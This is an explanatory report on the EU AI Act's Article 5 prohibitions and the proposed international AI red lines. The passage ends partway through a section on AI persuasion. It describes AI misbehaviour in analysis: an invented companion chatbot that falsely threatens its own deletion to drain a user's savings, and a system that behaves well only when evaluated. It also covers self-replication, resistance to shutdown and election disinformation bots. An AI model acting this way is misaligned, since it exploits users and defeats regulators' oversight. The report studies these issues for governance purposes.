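# EU AI Act prohibitions and proposed international AI red lines: what the gap is and whether law should close it

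## What the EU bans and what the red-line proposals ask for

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026. Its Article 5 bans a short list of AI practices, including social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or character and treating them worse for it) and certain kinds of manipulation and biometric surveillance. Since 2024, groups of scientists, former heads of state and campaigners have urged governments to agree on worldwide AI prohibitions, known as red lines. Their proposals cover AI help with biological weapons, autonomous cyberattacks, systems that copy themselves and systems that nobody can shut down, none of which Article 5 names.

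### How the AI Act sorts AI

The Act grades AI systems by risk, meaning the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The European Parliament (2024) describes four grades. The Act prohibits systems that pose an "unacceptable" risk. High-risk systems can damage people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and the Act allows them on the EU market if they meet a set of requirements. Systems whose risk comes from a lack of transparency carry a duty to inform people. Everything else counts as minimal risk and carries no further duties. Most AI falls in or near this lowest grade, and *Risk levels*, by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives spam filters, product suggestions and computer games as examples. The Act therefore usually permits dangerous systems subject to conditions and prohibits them only in exceptional cases. Red-line campaigners want prohibitions to cover more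 things.

These four grades apply to AI systems. *Article 3*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, defines an AI system as any machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A general-purpose AI model is a model that can perform a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many different systems. The Act regulates these models under separate rules, outside the grades. For example, a large language model is a general-purpose AI model, and a tool built on it to sift job applications is an AI system.

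The Act also assigns duties by role. *Article 3*, as given by the European Commission, defines a provider as anyone who develops a system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name, whether for money or free of charge. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The software firm that sells the recruitment tool is a provider, and the employer that runs it is a deployer. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes at home is neither, because the definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

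The July 2026 amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems but also banned systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026 (Radel-Cormann, 2026, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*).

The EU's prohibitions are binding law, which regulators and courts can enforce. Regulators elsewhere have mostly produced soft law on AI, as Nathalie Smuha observes in her *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*. Soft law consists of declarations, guidelines and pledges, which a state or company can ignore without legal penalty. For example, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which all 193 member states adopted, calls for a ban on social scoring but carries no fines, whereas a company that breaks the ban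 in Article 5 of the AI Act can be fined.

### What makes a prohibition a red line

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that two non-profit organisations launched in September 2025, defines red lines as specific prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". Ordinary safety regulation, by contrast, permits a risky use if the safeguards are good enough. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of red lines to arms control, where the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines treat certain risks as intolerable rather than as something to manage. The paper also links this principle to the EU's category of unacceptable risk. On that reading, the EU already has red lines, and the dispute is over which ones are missing.

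Some red lines restrict how people use AI, and others restrict how the AI system itself behaves. An essay on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, gives examples of both. A ban on using AI for mass surveillance in public spaces is a red line on use. It binds the police force or company that would run the surveillance, though the software may still be able to do it. A rule that AI must never give actionable help with biological weapons is a red line on behaviour. It binds the developer, who has to build a system that refuses everybody, including a user who has found a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets round the safeguards. Authorities can punish a forbidden use after the fact. Under the essay's proposal, developers would have to prove before release that a system will not cross a behavioural red line, on the ground that no fine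 can reverse a permanent loss of control.

Some proposals go further and ban the capability. A system that can copy itself but reliably does not would break such a ban, even though it would comply with a ban on the behaviour. Campaigners use the two wordings interchangeably more often than they should.

### Beijing and Seoul, 2024

Later campaigners keep citing a list of red lines that scientists drew up in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, at the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, the computer scientists Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Zhang Yaqin and Stuart Russell started the series in 2023. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) names the Safe AI Forum and the Beijing Academy of AI as the meeting's hosts. The newsletter AI Safety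 in China counted 24 signatories, including Bengio, Yao, Geoffrey Hinton and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs.

In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) the signatories proposed five lines and described the list as incomplete:

- An AI system should not be able to replicate or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and assist.
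- It should not act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- It should not substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction.
- It should not be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm.
- It should not be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines.

Every item describes the system, regardless of who uses it. The item on deception protects the others, because no test for self-replication or weapons knowledge can be relied on if a model can hide its abilities from testers. The signatories also outlined how the red lines could be enforced. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, countries would gain access to global markets only if an international audit approved their rules, and developers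 would carry the burden of proof. The group repeated the last demand at a meeting in Venice later that year. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* says developers must demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines like those from Beijing.

Two months after Beijing, companies and governments adopted a softer version at the AI Seoul Summit. On 21 May 2024, sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation can keep its risks below those thresholds.

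Beth Barnes, founder of the model-testing organisation METR, welcomed these thresholds as "red lines" in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the UK government press release that announced the pledges. That description is generous, because the Beijing lines are flat prohibitions, while the Seoul thresholds include an "unless" that lets a company release a model with the dangerous capability if it trusts its safeguards. The company also picks the threshold, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judges whether its model has crossed it. In the same release, Bengio called the pledges an important step and added that regulation would have to accompany them.

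The next day, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union agreed to help identify thresholds beyond which the risks from the most advanced AI would be severe without mitigation. Their statement, which the Australian government reproduces in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), gives as examples a model that meaningfully assists non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons and a model that evades human oversight through deception or by replicating itself without permission. The AI Act is dated 13 June 2024, three weeks later, so the EU had endorsed this description of the dangers before it signed its own law. Article 5 includes none of them, but nobody in Seoul had promised a ban.

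### The Global Call

The campaign that turned these scattered efforts into a demand for an agreement began on 22 September 2025, during the 80th session of the UN General Assembly. It is run by the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. More than 200 people and 50 organisations had signed by the launch, and the totals have since passed 300 and 90. The signatories include Hinton and Bengio, the former presidents Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, and senior staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two of the European Parliament's negotiators on the AI Act, Brando Benifei and Sergey Lagodinsky, also signed, so some of the people who shaped the EU's list of prohibitions evidently think international red lines are still needed.

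The signatories of the Global Call ask governments for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines", with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, which is less than four weeks away. The organisers picture an eventual treaty with a list of prohibitions, a way of verifying compliance and an independent body to oversee it. The campaign endorses no specific red lines and leaves their definition to talks between scientists and diplomats, but it publishes ten examples that it thinks could win wide agreement.

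On uses, the examples would prohibit:

- handing nuclear launch authority or critical command decisions to AI;
- weapons that kill without meaningful human control and clear human accountability;
- social scoring and mass surveillance;
- systems that deceive people into thinking they are dealing with a human;
- generating child sexual abuse material, and hidden or manipulative interactions with minors;
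- using systems more persuasive than human experts to manipulate large populations.

On behaviours, they would prohibit:

- the uncontrolled release of cyber-offensive agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure;
- deploying systems that facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction;
- developing or deploying systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation;
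- developing systems that people cannot immediately terminate once they lose meaningful control.

The division between uses and behaviours is rough. The persuasion example is listed under uses but depends on measuring a capability, and the cyber example is listed under behaviours even though it forbids a release, which is something a company does.

Leaving the list open probably made the coalition possible, but it also makes the signatures weaker evidence of support for any specific ban. Three hundred eminent people want governments to agree on red lines, but they may not all want, for example, a ban on self-improving AI. The organisers warn that their explanations may not match every signatory's views.

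### Seven domains, then six

The most detailed record of what such a list might contain comes from the Seventh Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and the rule of law that The Future Society held in London on 4 December 2025. In a closed session, 76 experts from 16 countries, including staff from AI companies and national AI safety institutes, discussed which risks nobody should ever permit. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) groups their answers into seven domains.

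The campaign held six workshops in five countries within six months and says the same six domains came up independently in every one: CBRN uplift (AI help that makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons easier to obtain), loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. The table compares these six with the Athens domains.

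| Domain at the Athens Roundtable | One line that participants discussed | Among the campaign's six? |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale manipulation, psychological exploitation and children's safety | No public release of systems that can shift beliefs or create emotional attachment on a mass scale | Yes, as two domains |
| Loss of control | No systems that update their own model weights in real time | Yes |
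| CBRN threats | No answers that help malicious actors develop such weapons | Yes |
| Cyber-offensive capabilities | No deployment of models that can communicate through hidden codes | Yes |
| Autonomous control of critical infrastructure | AI may recommend actions but never execute them without a human | No |
| Lethal autonomous weapons and military escalation | No AI system that can trigger a nuclear launch by itself | Yes |
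| Human rights and justice | No AI system that decides criminal sanctions | No |

Neither result is strong evidence of a global consensus. The Future Society cautions that the Athens lines gathered notable support without full agreement. "Independently" is also too strong a word for the six domains, because the same campaign convened all six workshops, including the Athens session, and people who accept an invitation to a red-lines workshop already tend to believe in red lines. The workshops do show which subjects this community puts first. Human rights and justice, the Athens domain closest to what Article 5 covers, is one of the two that are not among the campaign's six.

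### Two starting points

The EU and the campaigners started from different concerns. Article 1 of the AI Act, quoted by Eduverse in *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, says the law is meant to improve the internal market and promote the uptake of trustworthy AI, with a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The 2026 amendments are based on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU's power to harmonise market rules, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026). Legislators with that purpose look for products and practices that wrong particular people, such as a citizen given a bad social score or a child shown in a fabricated image. The scientists in Beijing started from "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity", and the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world organisation of national parliaments,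 lists the main areas of expert concern as offensive cyber capabilities, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control. The two sets of concerns overlap, since the campaign's examples also include social scoring and the advocacy group Global Partners Digital (2026) defines red lines entirely by their risk to human rights. But Article 5 contains no prohibition covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, self-replication or resistance to shutdown, and for these the EU relies mainly on the duties it places on providers of the most capable general-purpose models.

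## How an Article 5 prohibition works and where it stops

Article 5 began with eight prohibitions, which have applied since 2 February 2025. In the Act's own lettering they are:

- (a) No AI system may use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm.
- (b) No AI system may exploit weaknesses that stem from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, where this distorts behaviour and causes significant harm.
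- (c) Nobody may use AI to score people on their behaviour or character if the score brings them unjustified bad treatment, or bad treatment in an unrelated part of life.
- (d) Nobody may use AI to predict that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or from personality traits.
- (e) Nobody may use AI to build facial recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or from CCTV.
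- (f) No AI system may infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.
- (g) No AI system may sort individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation.
- (h) Police may not use AI to identify people remotely and in real time in public spaces, apart from a few listed exceptions.

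The European Commission's *AI Act* page now lists nine prohibited practices, with the two bans from 2026 counted as one. The main guide to the original eight is *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), published two days after the prohibitions took effect. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

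### Three acts, and who must not commit them

Article 5 is titled "Prohibited AI practices", but the legal scholar Patricia García Majado points out in *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* that it forbids three acts: placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. A company places a system on the market when it first makes the system available in the EU in the course of business, whether customers download it or access it online. A company puts a system into service when it supplies the system to a deployer for first use or starts using it itself. A public authority that writes and runs its own software to predict benefit fraud has therefore put that software into service, even though nobody sold it. The Act does not define "use", and the European Commission reads it broadly enough to include misuse that the developer could not have foreseen.

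Seven of the eight prohibitions cover placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. The eighth, on live biometric identification by police, forbids only use, so a firm may still sell such a system in the EU. García Majado finds the reason unclear. A likely reason is that police forces need a supplier for the uses the exceptions permit.

The prohibitions bind both providers and deployers, each for what it controls. A provider based outside the EU has to comply if it places its system on the EU market or if people use the system's output there. An employer who uses AI to read workers' emotions breaks the law even if the software's terms of use forbid that use. The Act exempts many free and open-source systems, but not those that fall under Article 5. It also exempts people who use AI for purely personal activities, but the European Commission never treats crime as purely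 personal, so a fraudster working at home is still a deployer.

Some of the prohibitions are much harder to trigger than others. García Majado calls a prohibition absolute if it depends only on the kind of system. Software that builds a face database by indiscriminate scraping is illegal whether or not it hurts anybody. Other prohibitions are conditional, because they also depend on an aim or a consequence. Social scoring, for example, is illegal only if the score leads to a kind of treatment the Act forbids. The bans on manipulation and exploitation are the hardest to trigger, because an authority must prove that several conditions all hold. The European Commission also wants authorities to interpret all the prohibitions narrowly, because a breach carries the Act's highest fines.

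### A companion chatbot under Article 5(1)(a)

In an invented case, a company offers Europeans an app in which a chatbot plays a devoted partner. The chatbot repeatedly and falsely tells one lonely user that the company will delete it unless she buys it virtual gifts. Within four months she has spent her savings of €30,000 and borrowed more.

The European Commission breaks Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions, which must be connected by a plausible causal link. The first is easily met because the company placed the system on the EU market.

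The second condition concerns the technique. A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people, and the threat of deletion fits that definition. The Commission's original proposal banned only subliminal techniques, so the case would have failed this condition because the user consciously read every message. The European Parliament proposed the wider wording that became law.

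On the European Commission's reading, it is no defence that nobody told the chatbot to lie, since a system can learn to deceive simply because deception improves its performance at its task. But the Commission's guidelines exclude manipulation that is "merely incidental", and falsehoods that a model produces by accident, if the provider has warned users and built in suitable safeguards. So the company would call the threat a hallucination, and the authority would need chat logs showing a pattern. The Court of Justice could also read "purposefully manipulative" more narrowly than the Commission does, because the phrase on its face suggests that somebody intended the manipulation.

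The technique must also distort the user's behaviour. It must appreciably impair her ability to make an informed decision, so that she makes a decision she would not otherwise have made. Authorities normally ask how an average member of the targeted group would react, a test borrowed from EU consumer law. Where the manipulation is highly personal, as it is here, they may look at the individual instead. They need not prove what she was actually thinking, only that the technique was likely to have this effect.

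The company would probably fight hardest on this point. It would argue that this is lawful persuasion because she knew the price of each gift, knew she was talking to software and enjoyed the conversations. According to the European Commission, persuasion is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people free to choose. A false threat does none of these things. Her awareness of the influence doesn't settle the matter either, since the ban also protects people who notice a manipulative technique but cannot resist it. The company would have a good answer if the chatbot had merely been charming, because the guidelines place a companion that uses human-like warmth to keep people engaged outside the ban, unless it is likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency.

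The fourth condition is significant harm, which can be financial. The factors include how severe the harm is, whether it accumulates, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed. Losing one's savings and going into debt should qualify, even if each gift cost only a few euros. A user who regretted spending €40 would have no case, however serious the deception.

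Finally, the harm has to follow from the technique. The company could point to causes outside the app, such as a bereavement or an older gambling problem, and say it could not have foreseen them. It could also show that it had tested the chatbot for this behaviour and capped monthly spending. The European Commission asks whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took appropriate steps to prevent it. In one of the Commission's examples, a well-being chatbot drives users to exercise until they have heart attacks. The ban applies even though the provider meant no harm, because the provider did not take adequate precautions.

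That makes this prohibition less absolute than it sounds. If good safeguards can take a manipulative chatbot out of the ban, Article 5(1)(a) resembles the Seoul commitments, with their qualifier "unless adequately mitigated", more than the flat prohibitions from Beijing. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) observes that many criteria in Article 5 are abstract and leave part of the risk assessment to the provider or deployer. The app company would therefore be the first to judge whether its chatbot is likely to ruin anyone. The paper also warns of "risk hacking", where companies choose a method of measuring risk that puts their system in a lower class.

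Article 5(1)(b) is a second ground for prohibition, and it does not require proof that the user's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. It covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The European Commission does not consider loneliness such a situation, because anyone can be lonely, but it says heavy debt may be one. Article 5(1)(b) might therefore protect the user only after the chatbot had left her heavily in debt, or from the start if she were fifteen.

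### What falls outside the Act

Article 2 excludes several areas from the Act, so the Article 5 prohibitions do not apply to them. The largest exclusion covers AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It depends on the purpose, not the organisation, so it also covers a private contractor working for an intelligence agency.

The reason lies in the EU's treaties. Kaminski and Selbst's *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* explains that the EU has only the powers its member states have conferred on it by treaty. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security solely to each member state. A recital of the Act (one of the numbered explanations that precede its articles) adds that public international law is the better framework for regulating lethal force. Even a majority in the European Parliament would therefore struggle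 to bring a national army's weapons under Article 5 without a treaty change. Two of the Global Call's examples, on nuclear launch authority and on weapons that kill without human control, fall largely into this area.

The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion. A company that sells one face recognition system to both the police and the intelligence services has to comply with the Act, because the Act covers law enforcement. It also covers Europol and the EU border agency Frontex. But an intelligence agency may use the same system for national security in ways that Article 5 forbids to the police. García Majado worries that governments will stretch the idea of national security to cover border control or predictive policing. The Court of Justice has provided some protection by holding that a state is not exempt from EU law merely because it calls a measure national security, so a private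 firm that collects the data for such a system, for example, still has to obey data protection rules.

A second exclusion covers research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service. The Act regulates products, and at this stage there is no product. The European Commission accepts that developers may experiment in the laboratory with manipulative techniques that would be illegal in a consumer app. The exclusion does not cover tests in the real world, so a town that wants to try out face recognition on volunteers during carnival has to follow the Act's rules.

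For companies that build AI for their own use, it is unclear where exempt development ends. The guidelines count in-house development as putting a system into service, while Article 2 exempts development. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, calls for clarification. The exemption matters for red lines because the Global Call's example on self-replication would forbid developing self-replicating systems as well as deploying them. If the EU added self-replication to Article 5 and left Article 2 unchanged, a laboratory could still legally train and test a system that copies itself, and the ban would apply only when the laboratory released the system or put it to use.

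Exports are the third gap. A European company that deals only with customers outside the EU may sell them a system that Article 5 would ban at home, as long as nobody uses the output in the EU. García Majado cites two sales from before the Act: the French firm Idemia/Morpho supplied face recognition to the Shanghai Public Security Bureau, and the Dutch firm Noldus supplied a tool for analysing facial expressions to China's Ministry of Public Security. The European Parliament proposed an export ban, arguing that practices that violate fundamental rights in Europe violate them elsewhere too, but failed to secure one in the negotiations. Unlike the national security exclusion, this gap was a political choice that legislators could reverse.

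### Why a dangerous capability slips through

None of these exclusions explains why Article 5 barely addresses a publicly sold chatbot that can help make a weapon. The prohibitions apply to general-purpose AI systems. The European Commission expects providers not to release any system that is reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way, and to build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse. Article 5(1)(a) can also cover deception that no human intended, so it already works partly as a red line on AI behaviour.

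But Article 5 prohibits only the behaviour it lists. Its ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), protects people's control over their own decisions but does not limit what AI enables them to do once they have decided. Suppose a man who has already decided to poison people asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, and it gives him accurate instructions. The chatbot has used no manipulative technique and has not distorted his decision, so the ban does not apply, however many people he could kill. It could apply if the chatbot had manipulated a wavering user into an attack.

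Article 5 divides cyberattacks in the same odd way. García Majado gives a chatbot that tricks people into revealing their passwords as an example of manipulation. An AI agent that gets into the same network through a software flaw manipulates nobody, so Article 5 does not cover it. A system can also copy itself to another server, or resist being switched off, without influencing anyone's decision.

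The guidelines come closest to the campaigners' concerns when the European Commission describes a system that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated, behaves well during the test and then resumes the undesired behaviour. The Commission calls this "particularly dangerous" because it defies human oversight, and says the Act may prohibit it if significant harm is reasonably likely. This closely resembles the fifth Beijing red line, on misleading designers and regulators. But it is a weak basis for a ban. An authority would have to show that the system distorted somebody's decision, perhaps that of the tester who approved it, and that this decision led to the harm. Most such tests also take place before release, when the research exclusion applies. Finally, such a broad reading would be hard to reconcile with the Commission's own advice to interpret the prohibitions narrowly.

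The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the guidelines apply the prohibitions to general-purpose systems, such as a finished chatbot, rather than to the models underneath. But dangerous capabilities usually sit in the model, and the Act's separate rules for models contain no equivalent of Article 5. Even the newest bans do not directly restrict capabilities. In a recital to the 2026 amendments, the European Union states that the ban on sexual imagery should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images.

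### Fines, authorities and dates

A company that breaks an Article 5 prohibition risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 7% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of up to €700 million. For EU institutions, the maximum is €1.5 million. Each member state decides whether and how much to fine its own public bodies, so in some countries a police force that illegally scans faces in a crowd may not be fined.

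Enforcement falls mainly to national market surveillance authorities, the bodies that police product safety. They can act on their own initiative or on a complaint from anyone. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the resulting system as fragmented. In France, the data protection authority handles points (d) to (h), while the audiovisual regulator and the consumer protection directorate share points (a) and (b), so two authorities would supervise the companion chatbot. A bill that Ireland published in February 2026 would divide the work among four existing bodies, including the central bank.

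The 2026 amendments give the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, sole supervision of most systems that a company builds on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, and of systems embedded in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise the companion app if it runs on an unrelated developer's model, but the AI Office takes over if the model's developer launches its own companion. A national authority can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

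The ruined user can complain, but to get compensation she would have to sue under national liability law. Kaminski and Selbst point out that the Act contains no individual right of redress, although courts may yet find that people can rely on some of its provisions directly.

Accounts of when enforcement began give two different years. The amended legal text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, sets out the stages:

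| Date | What began to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The eight original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | The chapters on governance and penalties, including the fines for breaking Article 5 |
| 2 August 2026 | The remaining general rules, including the chapter on market surveillance |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new prohibitions |

The Future of Privacy Forum dates enforceability to August 2025, which is correct for fines and for the deadline by which member states had to name their authorities. The Act's rules for investigating a system, including the right to complain and the procedure for cross-border cases, are in the market surveillance chapter and took effect a year later. For the first six months, the prohibitions were law but carried no penalty. According to a recital quoted by García Majado, the EU wanted them in force early partly for their effect on other proceedings, such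 as civil cases.

By early 2026, a year after the prohibitions took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement action under Article 5, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The system for investigating violations was still months from being in place, so the lack of enforcement is little evidence of how well companies were complying. Older laws already covered some of the same conduct. García Majado cites a 2021 case in which the Spanish data protection agency penalised the supermarket chain Mercadona for using face recognition to keep out people with restraining orders. Article 5 would not have prohibited Mercadona's use of the technology, because its ban on live identification applies only to law enforcement.

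## Proposed red lines on uses: surveillance, manipulation, impersonation, children and weapons

Six of the campaign's ten example red lines concern uses of AI. These six are the closest to the prohibitions in Article 5, but some match it much more closely than others. The EU has banned social scoring in nearly the terms campaigners want, while autonomous weapons are mostly outside its legal powers.

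### Social scoring

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* groups social scoring with mass surveillance. EU law treats them separately and covers social scoring well. Its ban on scoring applies to companies as well as governments, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in its analysis of the Commission's guidelines. An insurer breaks the ban if it refuses someone life insurance based on a bank's data about their spending that is irrelevant to their eligibility. A welfare agency breaks it if it uses the nationality of a claimant's spouse to estimate the risk of fraud. The ban still applies if the insurer or agency bought the score from somebody else, or if an employee approved the decision but the score played a large enough part in it.

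The ban covers only evaluations made over "a certain period of time", so it does not apply to a one-off rating in a single context. Banks may also still score loan applicants on relevant financial data, usually as users of a high-risk system. Most of the scoring that remains legal is ordinary credit, insurance and anti-fraud scoring, and there is no sign in the campaign's examples that anyone wants to prohibit it.

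### Mass surveillance

Article 5 bans some techniques of mass surveillance but not mass surveillance itself. The best-known ban, on live biometric identification by police, has three exceptions. Police may use this technique to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in listed crimes, such as murder, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

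Suppose police want to use the cameras in a city's railway stations to find a man suspected of murder. Their country must already have a law permitting such searches, because the Act does not authorise them. The police must assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database, although they can register late in an emergency. A court or an independent authority must approve the search. If there is no time to ask, the police may start the search and apply within 24 hours. If their request is refused, they must stop at once and delete everything they collected. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of the man they are looking for, and no decision that harms his legal position may be based on a match alone.

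These safeguards are serious, but the cameras still have to scan the face of everyone who walks through the station, and a commuter cannot tell a lawful search from an unlawful one. People who object to the scanning itself gain little from the safeguards. The police would point to the case of an abducted child, and anyone who wants a ban without exceptions has to accept that police could not use the scanning to look for that child.

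The ban's wording excludes more uses than its exceptions do, because it covers only "real-time" identification. Police who run last night's recordings through the same software do not break the ban. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first yearly assessment of whether the list of bans needs to change, classes cameras that identify suspects by their faces as high-risk.

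The ban on predicting crime covers only predictions about people based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use profiling software to support an officer's assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban also doesn't cover predictions about places, such as the streets where burglaries will happen next month, or predictions of administrative offences.

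The Future of Privacy Forum describes a Dutch case that shows what can go wrong with the tools that remain legal. The Dutch probation service used an algorithm called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to estimate whether offenders would commit further crimes. An investigation found that it misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, or about 11,000 a year if that rate held throughout. It relied on outdated data, breached privacy law and risked discrimination, and the justice ministry told the service to adjust it or stop using it. Article 5 could still permit a tool like this if it only supports a probation officer who works from the facts of the case, and the Act would then class it as high-risk.

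The ban on emotion recognition likewise covers only work and education, so a shop may use it on customers and a border agency may use it on asylum seekers. The Act classes those uses as high-risk, and whoever runs the system generally has to tell people about it. That duty doesn't apply where the law permits using the system to detect or investigate crime.

Several respondents to an EU consultation in 2025 asked for a ban on emotion recognition in migration. The European Commission saw no immediate need for one because it had no empirical evidence that the high-risk rules were too weak to protect people's rights. This is a poor reason, because those rules did not yet apply when the Commission wrote that in May 2026, so nobody could have had such evidence. The EU postponed the rules two months later. The Commission did put the subject on its list for further consideration.

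The campaign's wider wording comes from UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021). According to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*, the text says that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Gabriela Ramos, speaking for UNESCO, said in the South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* that such technologies are invasive and infringe human rights. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch, in *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021), welcomed the language on surveillance as something the draft AI Act was "sorely missing", and the final Act still lacks it.

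UNESCO's sentence covers everything that Article 5 leaves out, including recorded footage, predictions about places and emotion recognition at borders, as long as the use amounts to mass surveillance. But the text is voluntary, and the Inter Press Service pointed out at the time that the members adopting it included countries known to use AI for this kind of surveillance. Those governments presumably expected it to change nothing. The broad wording probably won universal support because it requires so little of governments.

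UNESCO's phrase "mass surveillance" would also be hard to enforce as it stands. A court would have to decide whether cameras in one railway station are enough to count, whether it takes ten stations, or whether it depends on the police keeping the results. Article 5 avoids this question by naming techniques, which makes it narrower but gives an authority something it can prove. Extending the list of techniques, for example to cover recorded footage or emotion recognition at borders, looks more promising than adopting UNESCO's phrase.

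### Persuading whole populations

In the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the line on persuasion applies only when somebody manipulates large populations with a system demonstrably more persuasive than human experts. The campaign's examples are personalised disinformation and coordinated operations against elections. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate who signed the call, fears "epistemic chaos", in which people can no longer agree on what is true.

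The EU's ban on manipulation depends on significant harm to particular people or groups, so it is a poor fit for elections. In an invented country with ten million voters, candidate A is about to win by 80,000 votes. Supporters of candidate B run chatbots that lie to five million voters about A. One in a hundred of those voters, or 50,000 people, switch from A to B. Each switch takes a vote from A and gives it to B, so the margin moves by 100,000 and B wins by 20,000.

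An authority could probably prove deception, and perhaps distorted behaviour too, which the European Commission takes to include interference with how people form opinions and beliefs. The difficulty would be proving harm. The Commission's guidelines list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and mention broader harm to society only as a possible addition to these. The number of victims counts, but the effect on each individual must still be "material and significant". None of the 50,000 voters has lost money or fallen ill, but their votes for a candidate they would otherwise have rejected changed who became president.

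Other EU rules apply to parts of this. The Act classes a system as high-risk if its maker intends it to influence an election or how people vote. The Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms assess and reduce the risks their services create for society, and a separate regulation governs political advertising. In its 2026 review, the European Commission found a significant number of political disinformation incidents, largely deepfakes, that did not clearly fit the high-risk list. It promised to clarify in guidelines whether some of them belong there. Respondents had proposed banning AI-generated personas for political messaging, but the Commission judged that this did not meet the threshold for a prohibition.

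Whether the EU needs a further ban depends partly on how persuasive these systems are. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report three experiments in which 76,977 people in the UK discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Extra training for persuasion increased a model's effect on opinion by up to 51%, and instructing it to use a particular strategy increased the effect by up to 27%. These increases are relative, so a 10-point shift in opinion would become about 15 points with the best training. Tailoring the argument to the individual made much less difference. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

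In a smaller study, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 participants in the United States debated online against either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents received basic personal information about the participant, such as age and political affiliation. With that information, GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans in 64.4% of the comparisons where the two were not equally persuasive. Without it, GPT-4 had no statistically significant advantage.

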